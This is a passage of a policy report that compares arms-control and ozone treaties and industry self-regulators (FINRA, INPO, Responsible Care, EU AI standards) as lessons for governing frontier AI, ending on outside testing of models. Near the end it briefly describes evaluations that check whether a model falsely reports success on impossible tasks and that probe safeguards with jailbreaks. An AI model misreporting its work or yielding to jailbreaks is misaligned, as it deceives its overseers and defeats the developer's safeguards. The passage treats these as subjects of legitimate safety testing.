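Members of the Biological Weapons Convention may not develop, make or stockpile germs and toxins except in types and amounts that suit peaceful purposes. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. The treaty's three sponsors (the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, now Russia) all have a veto there.

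The Soviet Union refused on-site inspection, as it had in the test ban talks, and the United States did not insist on it. President Nixon had already ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, on advice that germs were unreliable weapons and that nuclear weapons deterred enemies well enough. By the 1996 argument's measure of depth, the treaty was shallow for the United States, which gave up nothing more by signing, but would have been deep for the Soviet Union, which broke it.

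Within about two years of signing the Convention, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that made vaccines and secretly worked on weapons. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the Convention gave other members no way to check. The biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed in 1994 that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the site. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its scientists defected to Britain in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992.

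Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later moved to the United States, wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind when he visited American sites in December 1991. His account may be self-serving, but it describes how an assurance game fails. If Soviet leaders also believed the Americans were cheating, early inspections might have corrected that belief.

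In *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026), Richard Guthrie, who reports regularly on the Convention's meetings in Geneva, notes that biological weapons never spread as widely as many experts feared. He gives the Convention much of the credit. It probably deserves some, since it made the weapons disreputable, but most armies had little use for them anyway.

### Yearly declarations

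In 1986, members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) agreed to exchange yearly declarations on subjects such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. Their stated purpose was to "prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions" (*BWC confidence-building measures*). The Soviet Union filed declarations while it was running Biopreparat, its secret biological weapons program.

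In 2023, 106 states filed declarations, the first time the number passed 100. In 2024, 113 filed, about three in five of the Convention's current 189 members. According to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), most people in the field agree that the forms are not detailed enough to show whether a state is complying. A speaker told a UN session in August 2025 that members last changed the forms in 2011, and only slightly. Longer forms would reveal more but might put states off filing at all.

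Filling in the forms has some domestic benefit, because officials learn what their own country's laboratories are doing and ministries that seldom talk to one another have to do so. Some members also offer voluntary transparency measures as evidence that they comply, which other members regard as a distraction from binding verification. Nearly forty years of declarations have not led to verification, so the sceptics are right that declarations do not produce it by themselves. There is less evidence that declarations prevented it, since members did try to negotiate inspections and the attempt failed for other reasons.

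### The inspection protocol, 1995 to 2001

Yeltsin's admission and the discovery of an Iraqi programme after the 1991 Gulf War persuaded members that they needed something stronger. Talks on a binding protocol began in January 1995. By the spring of 2001, the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had a complete draft of about 200 pages. The draft would have required each member to declare its most relevant sites, and inspectors from a new organisation would have visited some of them at random. A member could also have demanded an investigation of a suspicious site or outbreak.

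In July 2001, the new Bush administration rejected the draft and said no changes could fix it. American officials argued that inspections would not catch a determined cheat and could expose the secrets of drug companies and of the country's defensive research. Their point about cheats has some merit. Suppose one of 1,000 declared sites hides a weapons programme, and inspectors would become suspicious of that site 80 per cent of the time and of an innocent site 2 per cent of the time. If they visited every site, they would expect to raise about 20 false alarms and would still have a 20 per cent chance of missing the guilty site. A cheat could also work at a site it had never declared.

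Supporters of the protocol replied that inspections can be useful without proving guilt. Biopreparat used civilian factories as cover, and regular visits would have made that cover harder to maintain. A false entry in a binding declaration would also have been a breach in itself, and much easier to prove than an intention to make weapons.

Countries other than the United States were also obstacles. Russia wanted definitions that might have narrowed the ban, and Iran and others wanted exporting countries to relax their controls on biological equipment. Nobody knows whether these states would have accepted the final text. But the talks worked by consensus, so one refusal was enough to stop them. CBW Events (2025) points out that without this rule the work could have continued, as a number of delegates wanted.

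The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and sends inspectors to commercial plants, with the support of the large chemical companies. Chemical weapons are easier to inspect for than biological ones, because a useful chemical arsenal takes tons of material that inspectors can measure, while a biological arsenal can be grown from a few vials.

### The working group of 2022 to 2026

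Members returned to the subject in 2022, when they created a working group to strengthen the Convention. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, quotes the group's mandate as allowing for "possible legally binding measures". The group's draft report would set up one body to review new science and another to organise help between members. Most delegations broadly support the draft, but Iran and Russia have raised objections, and in August 2026 the United States questioned the term "legally-binding" in the passages on verification.

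By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That figure makes the talks look healthier than they are, because agreement on any one paragraph lapses if delegates cannot agree on the whole. Much of the work on verification has gone into listing what future discussions of it might cover, so even a successful negotiation would leave the Convention without inspectors.

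The final session is due to open on 7 December 2026 and last five days. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding". A few delegates were already quietly suggesting moving the work to a different forum. Guthrie thinks the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons, would be an obvious choice.

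It was a bad sign that the annual meeting of members in December 2025 could not adopt a programme of work and dealt only with procedure. According to CBW Events (2025), none of the dozen or so delegations that spoke explicitly backed the Russian position. Russia did not need their backing to block the others.

### From Vienna to Kigali

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Governments still disagreed about controls on CFCs when they met in Vienna in March 1985, so they promised only to do research, share information and take "appropriate measures". Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

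| Year and place | Main obligations for richer countries |
|---|---|
| 1985, Vienna | No cuts |
| 1987, Montreal | CFCs: freeze from 1989, down 20% from 1993 and 50% from 1998. Halons (used in fire extinguishers): freeze from 1992 |
| 1990, London | CFCs: down 50% by 1995, 85% by 1997 and 100% by 2000. Halons: down 100% by 2000 |
| 1992, Copenhagen | CFCs: down 75% by 1994 and 100% by 1996. Halons: down 100% by 1994. HCFCs: down 35% by 2004, 65% by 2010, 90% by 2015 and 100% by 2030 |
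| 1997, Montreal | Methyl bromide (a pesticide): down 25% by 1999, 50% by 2001, 70% by 2003 and 100% by 2005 |
| 1999, Beijing | HCFCs: freeze on production from 2004 |
| 2007, Montreal | HCFCs: down 75% by 2010, instead of 65% |
| 2016, Kigali | HFCs: down 10% by 2019, 40% by 2024, 70% by 2029, 80% by 2034 and 85% by 2036 |

Most of these rules have small exemptions for essential uses. Poorer countries have later deadlines. For example, they had until 2010 to give up CFCs, and most have until 2045 to cut HFCs by 80 per cent.

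Many of the later entries deal with the side effects of earlier ones. Industry replaced CFCs with HCFCs, which do less damage to ozone, and then with HFCs, which don't damage ozone but trap a lot of heat, as the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) explains. By agreeing to cut HFCs in the Kigali Amendment, the parties used an ozone treaty to slow climate change, which is a case of spillover. The amendment had 164 ratifications at the last count by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO).

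Countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. The gases last for decades, so their level in the atmosphere falls slowly. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that their level over Antarctica has fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole appeared. If current policies continue, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

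The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to progress. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth smallest since 1992, according to Xinhua, and the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years. NOAA (2026), the American weather and oceans agency, attributes the 2026 hole's size to unusual winds. A NASA ozone scientist calculates that it would have been one to two million square miles larger at the pollution levels of the year 2000.

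### How the ozone rules got tighter

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 obliged its parties to review its controls at least every four years, with the help of expert panels. One panel assessed the science. Another included engineers from companies that used CFCs, so it could tell governments which uses industry could already do without. The parties therefore checked regularly whether their targets were still too weak, using advice they trusted.

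The parties could also act on the answer quickly. To control a new chemical, they need an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. To speed up cuts in a chemical already on the list, they need only an "adjustment", which takes effect for every party six months after the official notice. If consensus fails, a two-thirds majority can pass an adjustment, provided it includes majorities of both the richer and the poorer parties. In practice, the parties have agreed without voting, but a government that wants to block an adjustment knows it can be outvoted. In 1992, an adjustment moved the deadline for ending CFCs from 2000 to 1996.

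The Protocol penalized countries that stayed out by barring its parties from importing controlled substances from them, and later from exporting to them. Suppose a country would save 3 units by staying out and avoiding the cuts, but would lose 10 if the whole world stopped trading with it in these goods. If its loss grows in proportion to members' share of the market, it should join once that share exceeds 30%. The Protocol could not take effect until countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, and by then an outsider in this example would lose more than twice what it saved. The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these trade limits were the key to the treaty's success, and that they worked so well that members hardly ever had to use them.

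China and India were still reluctant to join. They used few CFCs per person but expected to build hundreds of millions of refrigerators. In 1990, the richer parties created a Multilateral Fund to pay the extra cost of switching away from CFCs. These parties promised $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if both countries joined, which they soon did. In November 2026, the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years.

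Some of the biggest producers changed sides too. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s because nobody would pay more for them. In 1986 it supported international limits because it feared that the United States would regulate alone and leave foreign rivals free to sell. Once governments had agreed on cuts, the large chemical companies could expect a market for new products that smaller competitors would struggle to make. Drug companies could expect no similar gain from biological inspections, which could only take up their time and expose their secrets.

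Anyone with the right instruments can check the treaty's results by measuring the air. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since 2012, although countries had reported almost no production. Researchers used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell sharply within about two years.

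The method has gaps. Scientists find more HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, in the air than governments' reports account for. At the November 2026 meeting, the parties asked for more analysis but could not agree on new monitoring stations or proposals to strengthen the treaty's institutions.

The Protocol also exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because negotiators expected this use to decline and very little to leak. Their use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 per cent leaks out instead of the expected 0.5 per cent. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Communications* which estimates that, at current rates, these leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery in the middle latitudes by about seven years.

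### Was ozone simply cheap to fix?

Many economists think the treaty's design mattered less than its low cost. Barrett reproduces an official US estimate from the 1980s that the cuts would cost the country $21 billion up to 2075. The benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths, would be $3,575 billion if other countries took part and $1,373 billion if the United States acted alone. On these figures, the United States did not face a prisoner's dilemma, because acting alone would bring it 65 times what it spent. Even if the estimate was ten times too high, the benefits would still far exceed the cost.

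The history of methyl bromide shows that cost mattered, because the same treaty covered it with the same panels and voting rules. Farmers had no equally good substitute for some crops, and in 2005, when use was supposed to end, the United States obtained exemptions for more than a third of the amount it used in 1991. Giving up most of the remaining uses took about another decade.

But the low cost of replacing CFCs cannot explain everything, because biological weapons were also easy to give up. The United States did so before there was a treaty. Letting outside inspectors into laboratories was harder, and the ozone treaty hardly needed that. The cost of replacing CFCs was also not fixed in advance. Manufacturers invested in substitutes because they expected the rules to tighten, and electronics companies did not discover that they could clean circuit boards without CFCs until they had to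 look for a way.

The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler (1997) suspected that the Montreal Protocol mainly formalized what countries were going to do anyway. They showed that by 1989 many countries had cut CFCs by more than the Protocol then required. Their explanation is fair for the earliest cuts in rich countries, although some companies were surely preparing for rules they saw coming. It does not apply to China and India, where CFC use was growing.

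Fear of the ozone hole certainly helped push governments to act, especially after 1988, when scientists had firmly linked the hole to CFCs. But a scare over biological weapons did not strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. In the autumn of 2001, weeks after the United States had rejected the convention's inspection protocol, someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists and killed five people, yet governments did not revive the protocol.

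### A small club or a broad agreement

The founders of an agreement have to decide whether to invite everyone or start with the most committed states. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, observe that many international organisations start with far fewer members than their designers eventually hope for, and argue that this can be a rational way to get deeper cooperation. A few committed states can set demanding rules and admit others once they are willing to accept them. If reluctant states are present at the start, they help write the rules and make them weaker.

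Suppose that five equally polluting countries would accept cuts of at most 80, 70, 60, 20 and 10 per cent. If all five must agree on one figure, they will settle on 10 per cent, and total pollution will fall by the same amount. If the first three go ahead without the others, they can agree on 60 per cent, and the total will fall by 36 per cent. The smaller group achieves more unless the other two countries raise their pollution by more than 65 per cent, for example because factories move there. If those two join later, they cannot weaken the 60 per cent rule without the founders' consent, but they can block stricter rules if every change needs consensus. The founders should therefore agree on how to tighten the rules before they let anyone else in.

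The ozone treaty fits this argument fairly well. The Protocol began with a few dozen signatories, including the main producers, and later took in most of the world. But not all the founders were keen. The United States wanted CFCs cut by as much as 95 per cent, and the European Community and Japan helped bring the figure down to 50. The latecomers didn't simply accept the founders' terms either, since poorer countries got ten more years and help with the costs. The treaty is a good example of what the political scientist Michael Gilligan argued in 2004, that an agreement can have both many members and deep cuts if it can ask different things of different members.

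The Biological Weapons Convention has broad membership but weak obligations. It offered every country the same terms from the start, and any member can now block a stronger version.

A small club would not necessarily have worked better for biological weapons. In 1972, Britain and a few like-minded countries could have agreed to inspect one another, but they would have found nothing, because the Soviet Union, with its huge secret programme, would have stayed outside. A club helps against such a danger only if it includes the states that pose it, or can penalise staying out heavily enough to make them join.

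### What an observer could have seen at the start

In the spring of 1985, the two treaties looked about equally weak on paper, but they already differed in two important ways. CFCs end up in air that anyone can sample, whereas the work in a germ laboratory can't be seen from outside. The governments in Vienna had also resolved to start work on a protocol with actual controls and aim to sign it in 1987. The Biological Weapons Convention provided for a review conference, but its members had set no date for agreeing on inspections.

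By September 1987 the observer could have seen from the text of the Montreal Protocol alone that the cuts were modest, but that the treaty already provided for regular scientific reviews, adjustments by majority vote and trade limits. Nobody could have counted on the Multilateral Fund, DuPont's decision to stop making CFCs or the low price of most substitutes, which all came later.

Two cases cannot show which of these features mattered most, especially since the ozone treaty had all of them and the Biological Weapons Convention had almost none. The ability to measure breaches from outside is probably the hardest to do without, because a majority that can tighten the rules will achieve little if nobody can tell who is following them. AI is closer to biological weapons in this respect, since a company can train a dangerous model inside its own buildings without emitting anything a rival could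 detect. An AI agreement would therefore need inspectors to collect much of the information that the ozone treaty got from atmospheric measurements.

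## Industry bodies that set standards for their own members

Companies in other industries have long written rules for themselves, and some of these rules need hardly any enforcement. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a loose association of engineers, publishes many of the technical standards that let computers exchange data. It has no inspectors and cannot fine anyone, but equipment makers follow its main standards because nobody will buy a router that cannot exchange data with other routers. Similarly, a phone maker that ignored the mobile network standards would be selling phones that could not make calls.

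These are compatibility standards, and a firm that departs from one usually hurts itself. The main exception is a firm so large that others have to adapt to it. In the 1990s, Microsoft added its own features to the web's standards, and many sites then worked properly only in its browser. AI companies already share a compatibility standard, the Model Context Protocol, which is a common way to connect AI models to outside software. Anthropic published it in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it within months. Their readiness to adopt it is little evidence of whether they would keep a burdensome safety rule.

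A firm can gain by quietly breaking a safety standard, because its product still works. From 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit. The cars drove well, so their owners had no reason to complain.

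The Internet Engineering Task Force has had the same difficulty. In 2000, it recommended that every network block outgoing data with a forged sender address, which attackers use to flood websites with traffic. Blocking this data costs a network money and mostly protects other networks. Many networks still don't do it, although they follow the Task Force's other standards.

### Why firms would want to police one another

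Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the whole industry often bears the cost when one firm fails. Suppose an industry has ten firms, and proper care costs each $10 million a year. A firm that skimps raises the yearly chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. An accident would cost that firm $500 million and the other nine a total of $1,500 million, through lost customers and stricter laws. Skimping then saves the firm $10 million a year and costs it $5 million on average, so it skimps. Skimping also costs the other firms an average of $15 million a year, so they have good reason to pay for inspections. If inspectors catch a skimping firm one year in four, any fine above $20 million makes care the cheaper choice.

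The shared cost gives the other nine firms a reason to watch the first, though it does not make the first firm careful. But they will count only their own losses. If an accident would also do $50 billion of public damage that no firm has to pay for, the industry will tend to set its standards too low, even if it enforces them perfectly.

### Securities dealers and FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American securities dealers, is the model for a planned AI standards authority. Its origins lie in the New Deal, when a 1933 law let industries write their own codes of fair competition. The Supreme Court struck that law down in 1935. According to Potter's *FINRA*, the securities industry worked to keep regulating itself, and the Maloney Act of 1938 allowed it to.

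The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, drafted most of the original bill. A committee of mostly large firms then revised it, hoping to keep as much autonomy as possible, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The FINRA Donation*. Congress agreed because, according to FINRA's *Our History*, the arrangement preserved the government's full authority over dealers without enlarging the new SEC or costing taxpayers more.

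The Act allowed dealers to form associations that would register with the SEC and discipline their members. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered in 1939. It remained the only general association of its kind, so a dealer that disliked its rules could not move to a more lenient one. In 2007, it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA.

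Membership was voluntary at first, but members could give one another trade discounts and charge outsiders the full public price. The trade limits in the ozone treaty worked similarly. By 1962, about 4,750 of the 5,785 registered dealers had joined. In 1983, Congress required nearly all the rest to join.

FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and a firm that it expels generally cannot deal with the public. The SEC hears appeals, approves FINRA's rules, inspects its work and can remove its officers. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC when the NASD was being set up, compared the government's role to a loaded shotgun behind the door. Members of a purely private body may break competition law if they agree to punish a rival, but the law that governs FINRA removes much of that risk.

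FINRA filed 730 disciplinary actions in 2024, expelled four firms and barred 182 people from the industry, according to its *Key Statistics*. In 2020, it filed 808 and barred 246. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland, which counts cases differently, found 431 in 2025, 22 per cent fewer than in 2024. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that the total FINRA ordered firms and people to pay rose by 77 per cent over the same year, to $154 million. Small firms have long complained that FINRA picks on them because they cannot afford to fight back, according to InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA’s ire as actions against firms* (2026). These figures show that FINRA punishes its members, but not how much misconduct it misses.

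Its predecessor, the NASD, missed a great deal. In 1994, the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz studied dealers' price quotes for 100 heavily traded shares on Nasdaq, a stock market the NASD owned. Dealers could quote prices in eighths of a dollar, but for 70 of the shares they almost never used the odd eighths. The gap between a dealer's buying and selling prices was therefore at least 25 cents, when it might have been 12.5. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and later sold them could lose an extra $125.

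The SEC's 1996 report criticised the NASD for enforcing its rules unevenly and letting these dealers unduly influence regulation. In a settlement, the NASD agreed to separate its regulatory work from its stock market, give outsiders at least half the seats on its board and spend an extra $100 million on enforcement. It agreed to these changes only after two academics had studied price records and the federal government had then investigated.

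Government regulators can also miss misconduct that an industry body fails to catch. Bernard Madoff, who ran one of the largest frauds in history, had held senior positions at the NASD, and its inspectors examined his brokerage firm. The SEC's inspector general later found that the SEC had received six substantial complaints about him between 1992 and 2008.

### Nuclear power and INPO

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but the accident hurt every company with a nuclear plant because public support fell and the government temporarily stopped licensing new reactors. By the end of the year, the companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the subject of political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*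 (2010) notes that a panel set up by President Carter had recommended creating INPO.

The Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation* describes how the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspected 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months. Each team consists of INPO staff and engineers on loan from other power companies. They spend about two weeks watching how people at the plant work. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5.

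INPO does not make its ratings public, but at a yearly meeting it tells the assembled chief executives how each plant did. The head of a badly rated plant has to face colleagues who know that an accident there would hurt them too. The companies also jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires INPO membership and charges well-rated plants lower premiums.

Under the American Price-Anderson Act, if a nuclear accident does more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the country's reactors must help pay. Their maximum contribution was $5 million per reactor at the time of Three Mile Island and is now roughly $160 million.

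Peer pressure did not always work. INPO spent years urging the managers of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, to improve. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent a scathing report to the company's directors, and both the chairman and the president soon left. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by King and Lenox, reports that by the late 1990s INPO had twice given its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The NRC made its own inspections and ordered one shutdown.

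INPO's leaders told a government commission in 2010 that self-regulation had transformed the industry's safety, as World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but nuclear plants did become more reliable. In 1980, American reactors produced about 56 per cent of the electricity they would have produced running at full power all year. By the early 2000s, the figure was about 90 per cent, and emergency shutdowns had become rare.

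It is hard to tell how much of this was INPO's doing. The NRC tightened its own rules after 1979, and every plant belonged to INPO, so there were no non-members to compare them with. Reliable plants also earn more money, so much of INPO's advice was good for business. And both INPO and the NRC missed the corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

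Confidentiality is another difficulty. Managers are probably franker with inspectors who will not publish what they hear, but people who live near a plant cannot learn its rating. A campaign group sued to see the INPO reports that the NRC held, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the NRC could keep them secret.

After the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010, a presidential commission wanted the oil industry to copy INPO. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said that a new body would have to supplement strong federal regulation. One idea was for the body to share its findings with insurers and government regulators, according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010). The commission doubted that the American Petroleum Institute could set reliable standards because it was also the industry's main lobbyist, as Safety+Health's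 *Government, industry unprepared for risks* reports. The industry still set up its Center for Offshore Safety inside the American Petroleum Institute in 2011.

INPO also benefited from limited competition among its members. In its early years, most power companies had a local monopoly, so they lost little by showing a visiting engineer how their plants worked. Oil companies, by contrast, compete for the same fields and guard their methods. AI developers are more like oil companies in this respect, and an engineer visiting from a rival could learn a lot about their methods as well as their safety practices.

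### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Polls found that the American public blamed the whole chemical industry for the conduct of its worst members. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts.

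The American chemical industry's main trade association adopted Responsible Care in 1989 and required every member to take part. The program's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. For example, companies had to keep reducing their waste but could choose by how much, and King and Lenox point out that using less office paper would have been enough. Each company assessed its own progress once a year on a form signed by its chief executive. The association could expel members but never did so for breaking the codes.

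King and Lenox published their test of the programme in 2000. They used the reports on toxic emissions that American factories must file with the government, and covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the firms belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The members were mostly large and owned about a third of the facilities.

Some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, so the study weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity:

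weight = 1 / (size of spill, in pounds, that a company must report).

A company must report a spill of arsenic if it reaches one pound, but a spill of isopropyl alcohol only if it reaches 5,000 pounds. A pound of arsenic therefore counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. King and Lenox then estimated how much pollution to expect from a facility of a given size making a given type of product, and measured how far each facility's pollution was above or below that level.

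The firms that joined tended to pollute more than similar firms that stayed out. They may have wanted the programme's good name as protection, or they may have had the most to learn from it. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant when the study compared each firm with itself over time, but this test could detect an effect only from firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about saying that the programme made its members worse, but more confident that it did not make them improve faster.

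Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half. The decline sped up after 1990, but almost entirely among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the firms outside it. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully from the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

The economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found more mixed results in 2013, using data up to 2001. They estimated that Responsible Care raised its members' toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme, but cut accidents by about two-thirds. The programme probably helped companies do what was already in their interest, since an accident damages a company's own plant and injures its own workers, while the neighbours breathe most of the pollution.

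Responsible Care changed soon after the first study. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the industry as replying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required outside verification. By the later 2000s, independent auditors had to certify every member's management system. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King credits the research with helping to bring this about.

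Researchers have much less evidence on whether certification reduced pollution. Because the rule applied to every member, they had no lasting group of uncertified members to compare with the certified ones. The auditors also mainly checked whether a company had a sound system for managing its risks, which a company can have while still choosing modest goals.

### Europe's late standards for AI

The European Union is trying a different arrangement, in which the law sets the aims and standards bodies supply the details. Its AI Act has strict rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring or law enforcement. If a system meets an official European standard, the authorities presume that it obeys the parts of the law that the standard covers. Companies can comply in other ways, but must then prove that they have complied.

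In May 2023, the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards by April 2025. They missed this deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. Adam Leon Smith attributes the delay partly to the complexity of the task, scarce resources and the need for agreement in an unusually large and varied committee. The committee also had no existing international standards to borrow from for parts of the AI Act.

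CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the emergency measures the two bodies took in October 2025. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. If a draft did well in public consultation, the members would skip the formal vote on it and leave any remaining comments for the next version. The two bodies aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that these measures could undermine consensus.

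The first standard, published in July 2026, covers quality management, meaning the procedures and records a company uses to control how it builds an AI system (CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026)). It gained legal effect in October. The others were still in development on 21 October, according to European Parliament Research's updated briefing *AI Act* (2025). The risk management standard reached public consultation in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists its publication date as March 2027, nearly two years after the original deadline.

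In May 2026, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that other safety laws already cover. One of its stated reasons was that the standards were missing. A company that dislikes the rules could therefore gain by working slowly on the standards. There are also innocent explanations for the delay, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is deliberate. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)).

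By October 2026, the European Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, which include frontier models. It points developers to a code of practice instead, but following the code does not bring the legal presumption of compliance that following a standard would. Europe's first AI standard took more than three years, and developers released several generations of models in that time. By comparison, the ozone treaty's members could tighten their controls on a listed chemical within months of a decision.

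### When self-regulation grew stronger

| | NASD and FINRA | INPO | Responsible Care before certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How one firm's failure hurts the others** | Investors lose confidence | Shared accident costs, public opposition, stricter rules | The industry's reputation suffers |
| **Sanctions** | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Higher insurance costs, embarrassment, referral to the NRC | Expulsion, never used |
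| **Inspectors** | The body's own staff | INPO staff and engineers from other companies | None |
| **Government backstop** | The SEC | The NRC | None for the codes themselves |

Each of these bodies began in response to a threat to its industry's reputation, but Responsible Care shows that such a threat is not enough to make the rules work. A trade association can respond by improving its members' behaviour or, usually more cheaply, their image. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation needs penalties that "informed outsiders" control. Outsiders have less reason to excuse a member, but they can punish only what they can find out. King and Lenox could do their study only because the law already required factories to report their emissions.

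Three cases cannot show how much each condition contributes, since INPO and FINRA have both sanctions and a strong regulator. But all three bodies began modestly and grew stronger mostly because someone outside the industry forced change. An act of Congress made NASD membership compulsory, and the NASD's board changed after a federal investigation. INPO got the changes it wanted at Peach Bottom after the NRC had shut the plant. Responsible Care brought in auditors after outsiders had published evidence that it was not working.

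AI developers already share some of one another's risks, since a disaster at one company would probably bring stricter laws for all of them. But a disaster could also send the company's customers to its rivals, and no law makes developers pay for one another's accidents. A government could copy the Price-Anderson Act and require every frontier developer to contribute to a shared fund when one of them causes great harm. Each would then have a financial reason to want the others inspected. A company cannot lose more than it owns, though, so the fund would encourage care against accidents that the developers could afford to pay for but add little protection against the far larger ones that worry people most about AI.

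## AI companies opening their models to one another and to outside testers

Shared evaluation is the least demanding of the four target states, and AI developers have made the most progress towards it. Since 2024, several have let government institutes, non-profit groups or rivals test their models, and a few outside evaluators now work in the companies' offices. But testers still use different methods, and a developer whose model does badly usually doesn't have to do anything about it.

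### What an evaluation measures

An evaluation of a frontier model can measure what the model is able to do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards work. To measure ability, a tester might have the model try to break into a practice computer network a hundred times and count the successes. To measure tendencies, the tester might give the model an impossible programming task and see whether it falsely reports success. To measure safeguards, the tester tries jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to help with something its developer forbids.

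Some tests need only the public version of a model. But filters outside the model may block dangerous answers that it would have given, so a tester who wants to know what the model can do needs the developer to relax them. Testers can explain the model's behaviour more easily if they can read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, which developers often hide from the public. To find out whether training rewarded bad behaviour, they need training records and checkpoints, copies of the model saved at earlier stages of training. Some methods also need the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds.

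A model's performance also depends on the software around it. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI model hosting company Hugging Face, points out that better software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Two honest testers who use different software can therefore get different results for the same model.

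### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of the filters outside their models for these tests. Otherwise, OpenAI (2025) used the public interface to Claude that is available to any programmer.

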